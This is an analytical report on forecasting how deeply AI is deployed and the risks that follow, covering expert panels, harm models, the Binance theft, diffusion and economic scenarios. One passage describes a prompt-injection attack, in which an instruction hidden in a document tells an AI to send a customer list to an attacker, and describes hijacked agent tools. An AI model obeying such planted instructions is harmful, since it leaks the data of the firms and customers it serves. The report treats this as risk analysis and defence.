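The most useful published forecast of depth comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert also saw a 75% chance that the share would exceed 9%.

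*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page on the same question, lists the panel's forecasts for nearer dates as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The series the panel was predicting stood at 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it rose steadily in between, it was about 5.5% at the end of 2025, so the 4% forecast was too low.

That error arose because the survey showed the experts a baseline of 2%, from an early version of the underlying study, and the economists later revised their estimate to 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% was predicting a ninefold rise, but from the revised baseline the same answer is a 4.4-fold rise. Nobody knows whether experts who saw the correct baseline would have kept the same forecast level or the same growth rate.

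If the share keeps gaining about 1.3 points a year, it will be a little over 8% at the end of 2027 and about 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by about 28% a year, it will be 9% in 2027 and 19% in 2030. The panel's median forecast of 18% for 2030 would therefore require growth to stay close to 28% a year for four more years. That is possible, but a range of 12–19% is a better starting point than the median alone.

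The prediction market gave a 38% chance that the 2027 value would be 5–10% and a 14% chance that it would be less than 5%. The 14% looks too high because the series is already above 6%. Only a small amount of play money was at stake.

Forecasts of what AI can do have a longer record, but it doesn't transfer well to adoption. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close to the result on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. A forecaster who raises every forecast to correct for those misses could easily overestimate adoption, because a model that passes a test in March may not reach an insurer's claims system for years.

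### Writing a question that can be settled

The expert panel's experience shows how forecasting questions can go wrong. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters read it in opposite ways. The question on work hours gave the existing estimate as a range, 1.3% to 5.4%, without specifying which point in a future range would count. If no new edition of the study appears, experts appointed by the organisers will choose a similar study. Because surveys of AI use differ so widely, that choice could affect the outcome more than any change in workplaces.

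A subtler mistake is to confuse a share with a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objects to how the panel's report did this. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, and the report treated the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But if every forecaster is sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", their forecasts imply almost no chance that most panellists will. A forecaster could make the same mistake about depth by treating the expected share of hospitals that will depend on AI as the probability that most hospitals will.

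For intensity, a question that avoids these problems might read:

*What percentage of US work hours will generative AI assist in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to the "Work Hours Assisted" series on FRED as it appears on 1 April 2028? If the survey's wording changes before then, the last quarter under the old wording counts, provided it is no earlier than the second quarter of 2027. Otherwise the question is void.*

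Setting a fixed date for reading the series deals with revisions, and the last two sentences deal with a break in the series. Forecasters should give a median and a range, because a yes or no at some threshold leaves out most of what they know.

Dependence needs an event. The hypothetical benefits office that decides 1,000 applications a day could be the subject of this one:

*On the first working day in 2027 when the office's main AI provider reports an outage of at least six office hours, will the office decide at least 20% fewer applications than its average for the same weekday over the previous eight weeks? If there is no such outage, or the office doesn't publish its daily count within 30 days, the question is void.*

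The question should still count if the office switches to another supplier that morning, because a working second supplier is part of its fallback. It should also name the provider and the status page, or people will argue afterwards about whether the outage qualified.

Both questions can be tried on old data before anyone forecasts them. Two people who haven't discussed the wording should each settle both questions for several past dates. If they disagree, the wording should be revised. For the benefits office, the trial would also show how often decisions fall by 20% on days when nothing is wrong. If that happens one day in ten, a drop during the outage would be poor evidence of dependence, and the threshold should be higher.

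## What does the gap mean for forecasts of deployment-driven risk?

Forecasting harm from AI requires an estimate of how far organisations have deployed it. Headline adoption rates are the wrong measure for most risks, although they are the easiest to find, and they can overstate or understate deployment.

A model with three terms shows where the figure comes in:

expected harm = c × e × (1 − k).

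c is the harm AI would cause in a year, per dollar of work, if nobody prevented or repaired any of it. It depends on what the system can do. A model that drafts payment instructions can make an embarrassing mistake, whereas one that sends them can empty an account. e is the value of the work that organisations entrust to AI. k is the share of the harm that they prevent or repair, for example by checking results, limiting an agent's access or keeping people who can take over.

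If the harm is output lost in outages, c is the share of time AI is down, e is the output that passes through AI, and k is R, the share of that output the fallback can maintain. The expected loss, as a share of all output, is then c multiplied by D.

### Too high in one industry, too low in another

Two invented industries each produce $100 billion of output a year. In both, c is five cents per dollar, and firms prevent or repair 80% of the harm.

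| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that report using AI | 25% | 5% |
| Share of output that firms entrust to AI | 1% | 40% |
| Expected harm, using the adoption rate | $250 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm, using the share of output | $10 million | $400 million |

In industry A, many firms use AI for small jobs. In industry B, one large clearing house uses agents to settle 40% of all transactions, and hardly any other firms use AI. The adoption rate overstates the harm in A by a factor of 25 and understates it in B by a factor of eight. B is therefore 40 times as risky as A, although the adoption rate makes A look five times as risky as B.

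The US economy as a whole looks more like industry A. About 25% of firms report using AI, while the central estimate for the share of tasks that daily users hand over to AI was 0.8%.

Risk can also grow without any change in the adoption rate. Suppose every firm in an industry already uses AI, and the share of work they give it rises from 2% to 10%. Expected harm grows fivefold while the adoption rate stays at 100%.

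Multiplying averages causes another error, because the firms that entrust the most work to AI may also be the least able to stop the resulting harm. One firm might entrust 90% of its work to AI and let 80% of the harm through because it dismissed the people who used to check. Another firm of the same size might entrust 10% and let 10% through. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 45%, gives 22.5%. Multiplying within each firm first and then averaging gives 36.5%, so using the averages misses more than a third of the harm.

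### Which risks grow with what

| Risk | Grows mainly with | Better measure than the adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Average depth of use | Share of work that AI takes over |
| Loss of human skill | Average depth, over years | Output on days without AI |
| Simultaneous failure | Shared suppliers | Share of firms that rely on the largest supplier |
| Hijacked or faulty agents | A few deep deployments | What agents may do without approval |
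| Very fast AI research | AI use inside AI laboratories | Pace of research at the leading developers |
| Misuse by individuals | What available models can do | Tests of models that anyone can obtain |

Forecasts of job displacement can reasonably use the average depth of AI use. A thousand firms that each hand over 1% of their work displace about as much labour as ten firms of the same size that hand over all of it. Loss of skill also depends on average depth, but it takes longer to appear and varies with how often people still practise.

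The risk of simultaneous failure can fall while adoption rises. If 20% of an industry's firms use AI and 80% of those buy it from the same supplier, that supplier's failure would hit 16% of firms. If adoption rises to 30% but the largest supplier's share drops to 40%, its failure would hit only 12%. Financial supervisors' supplier registers are therefore more useful for estimating this risk than surveys of AI use.

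A few deep deployments can create a large risk while barely changing national adoption statistics. If each of n deployments has an independent chance q of a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% with 100 deployments and 63% with 1,000. The additional 900 deployments would raise the adoption rate among roughly six million US employers by at most 0.015 percentage points.

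Misuse by individuals hardly depends on business adoption, because a criminal can use AI against a firm that doesn't use it. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hackers had stolen more than $600 million in cryptocurrency in 2026 by late April. Groups linked to North Korea used AI to make deepfakes, deceive staff and find security flaws. The total doesn't measure AI's contribution, since such groups also stole cryptocurrency before they had these tools. Wider business adoption could reduce this risk if firms use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do.

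### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and its internal AI tools.

Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the hack. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software from plain instructions, in its headline. The security executive cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* thinks the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. His account fits the known sequence of events better. Hackers who had already compromised an engineer's computer might have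 found another route to the money, so it would be wrong to count the whole $6.34 billion as harm from AI.

A survey would have counted Binance as one firm that uses AI, regardless of what its tools were allowed to access. Operational dependence would also have been a poor guide to the risk, because hackers could have exploited the AI tool's access even if every engineer could have worked just as well without the tool. For hijacking, e should therefore measure the money and systems the AI can access rather than the output that would stop without it.

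How well Binance coped depends on whose losses are counted. Its co-chief executive said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which would leave a shortfall of about $127 million. Replenishing assets doesn't recover the stolen money, so if Binance used its own funds, k is 98% for its customers but much lower for its owners. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, adds that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, which makes another theft less likely but doesn't reduce the loss from this one.

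The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, argues that the danger grows with the number of systems a firm connects to its AI. In one common attack, someone hides an instruction in a document the AI has to read, such as "send the customer list to this address". If the AI can only write summaries, the attack achieves little. If it can also search company files and send email, it may send the list to the attacker. He therefore recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He also wants firms to be able to cut off an agent immediately.

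Such limits cap the loss. Suppose an agent may send payments of up to $10,000 without approval, at most 50 an hour, and the firm takes six hours to notice a hijacking. The firm can lose no more than 10,000 × 50 × 6, or $3 million. Noticing within one hour would cut that to $500,000. Six hours can be too slow. In a case that Google published in September, an attacker used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in less than six hours.

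AI can also contribute to a large loss without anyone hijacking it. Coinkite, a Canadian company, used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard devices, which store the keys to people's bitcoin. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the tools missed a flaw in how two parts of the software interacted, and attackers stole more than $100 million. Human reviewers might have missed the flaw too. How much the AI contributed to the loss depends on whether Coinkite checked less by hand because it had the tools. Either way, one firm's use of AI for one task was enough to expose customers everywhere.

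### Does slow diffusion limit the danger?

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. They meant "normal" to include technologies that transform society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the part of this argument that matters most for deployment forecasts in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

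The premise that organisations change slowly has good support. Generative AI still assists only about 6% of US work hours. Even Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, agrees that reorganisation takes time. In a September 2026 talk, reported by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, he said that the range of tasks AI can complete alone doubles every four to seven months, but that large firms see little benefit until they pay to reorganise their data and supply the models with context.

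A forecaster can infer low risk from slow diffusion only by assuming that the slow organisational changes that delay the benefits also delay the harms. This is plausible for job displacement, because an insurer can't replace its claims staff until its claims process works without them. It is much less plausible for agents with wide permissions, because one team can connect an agent to the company's files in an afternoon, while the security department may need a year to write rules for it. In that case, slow organisational change keeps k low but increases the risk.

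Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience (k in the three-term model) the most neglected defence. They don't claim that slow diffusion protects against everything. Their argument is therefore a good reason to lower forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but not of AI-assisted theft.

### Could AI research speed up first?

One reply to the diffusion argument is that AI could automate AI research inside a few companies before most of the economy has reorganised. Better models would then raise c, the harm a system can do, even at organisations that had not changed how much they entrust to AI.

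Such a change would barely show up in national data. If the leading AI developers employed 20,000 researchers and engineers between them, and AI took over all of their work, this would affect about 0.01% of US workers. A survey of all businesses would miss a change that small, however deeply those developers used AI.

AI use inside laboratories is already deep, as Anthropic's heavy use of agents shows. But the overall pace of research depends on the work that AI can't yet do:

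speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s),

where a is the share of research work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that part.

| Share of research work that AI does ten times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much work remains for people, such as choosing questions and judging results, and how long the experiments take. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. This is evidence against full automation with the models they tested, but much weaker evidence against a large speed-up in a laboratory where people choose the questions and agents do most of the rest. The result may not hold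 for newer models, and Kapoor and colleagues, who take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, plan to repeat the test.

Both sides could be right about their own subject, since AI research might accelerate at three companies while the average insurer takes ten years to rebuild its claims process. Forecasts of AI research should therefore rely on evidence from AI laboratories, and forecasts of job displacement should rely on evidence from other organisations.

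### Dependence that builds up slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a hijacked agent or a sudden jump in capability. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Competition pushes each organisation to hand more of them to AI, since one that refuses may lose to rivals. People would then find it hard to reverse the process because they would have lost the necessary bargaining power and skills.

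The claim about competition has some support. Many of Anthropic's customers said they were using AI to grow without hiring, and a rival that kept hiring would have higher costs. But regulation, customers' preferences and the cost of AI's mistakes can discourage organisations from relying on AI, and most still entrust very little to it.

Reversal gets harder over time if firms stop training people to work without AI. Suppose 60% of a firm's output passes through AI, and its staff could at first maintain 90% of that by hand. Each year 15% of the people with the old skills leave, and the firm replaces none of them. After five years 44% remain, so R falls from 90% to about 40%. D, the share of total output the firm would lose without AI, rises from 6% to 36%. The firm uses no more AI than before, so a dashboard of messages or tokens would show no change. This loss is likely if a firm neglects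 the old skills, but it can avoid the loss by rehearsing its old process and training new people.

The most doubtful premise is that institutions would stop serving people they no longer need. Many states already pay pensions to people who will never work again, because those people vote and have legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting and rights could weaken too once people contribute less. Business data can't settle that dispute, but they can show whether the early stages of the predicted process are happening. Low adoption today doesn't count against the prediction, because its proponents expect the process to be slow.

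### From assumptions about use to economic outcomes

Forecasts of job displacement also need some way to get from AI use to wages and employment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, built a model of the US economy up to 2030 that does this. They divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one contract review. The central calculation is

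productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a,

where m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, d is the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI, and a is the gain on each instance, in logarithms. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. Productivity here means output relative to labour and capital combined.

An adoption rate would overstate d because firms use AI for few tasks and only some instances of each. Korinek and colleagues therefore set d at 10% for mid-2026. With m at 14% and a at 0.35, this implies that AI has so far raised productivity by about 0.3%. Using the employment-weighted Census adoption rate of 32% as d would have given 0.9%. Their 10% is still a judgement, as nobody has measured d directly.

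They then set out three scenarios for the start of 2030, without attaching probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All task instances done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
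| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment in those occupations | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that mainly because firms invest in computers and other equipment to do the automated work, so the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

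Even if AI use stays the same, the outcomes depend heavily on how the economy adjusts. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues varied how quickly wages adjust in the occupations that AI affects. If those wages fall freely, they end up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3% higher, but unemployment reaches 24%. The average wage in the extreme scenario also depends on how easily investment can expand, and ranges from 9% below to 30% above its level without AI.

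GDP can therefore grow strongly while workers lose out. Korinek and colleagues kept AI's reach, use and productivity the same as in the substantial scenario but assumed more automation, no new tasks for people, slower job searches and scarce capital. GDP still rose by 7.2%, but workers' total income fell. Restoring the income of workers in the affected occupations would have taken 84% of the gain in GDP.

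The model can't settle the dispute about AI research, because in it AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, so that a fixed share of GDP buys more research. Better research doesn't then automate more work. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the speed-up a likely lower bound. The web version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Other reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one already understated what the data show. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and advanced robots. It is useful for forecasting job displacement but not the other risks in the table above.

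### What should change a forecast

Most of the economic differences between the three scenarios appear only after 2027, so a forecaster who waits for GDP data will learn late which scenario is unfolding. AI use should differ between the scenarios much sooner. Korinek and colleagues assume that m and d follow S-shaped curves, and the mid-2027 values below are calculated from those curves.

| Scenario | Task instances done with AI, mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Growth in a year |
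|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 37% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 221% |

The share of US work hours that AI assists has recently grown by about 28% a year, which is closest to the modest scenario. This measure doesn't count the time agents work on their own, so it could miss a shift towards delegating work to them. But if the share doubled within a year, the modest scenario would become hard to defend.

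Suppose a forecaster gives the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Expected unemployment in the affected occupations in 2030 is then 4.9%. The forecaster also puts the chance of assisted hours growing by at least 70% in the next year at 5%, 50% and 80% in the three scenarios, respectively. If hours grow that fast, the scenario probabilities become 12%, 58% and 31%, and expected unemployment rises to 8.4%. If they don't, expected unemployment falls to 3.6%.

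Other observations should move other forecasts:

| Observation | Forecast it should move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep at least 90% of output in unannounced tests without AI | Loss of skill | Down |
| Most firms connect a second supplier that runs on a different cloud | Simultaneous failure | Down |
| More agents may move money or change live systems without approval | Hijacked or faulty agents | Up |
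| Expert reviewers accept papers that agents wrote without help | Very fast AI research | Up |
| Models that anyone can download get much better at finding security flaws | Misuse | Up |
| The BTOS adoption rate rises from 25% to 30% | Job displacement | Slightly up |

Incidents such as the Binance theft are harder to interpret because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 companies have given agents wide permissions, and a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of disaster per company is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. At least one disaster in a year raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 87%. A year with no disasters lowers it only to 29%, because even at the higher rate more than a third of years would have none.
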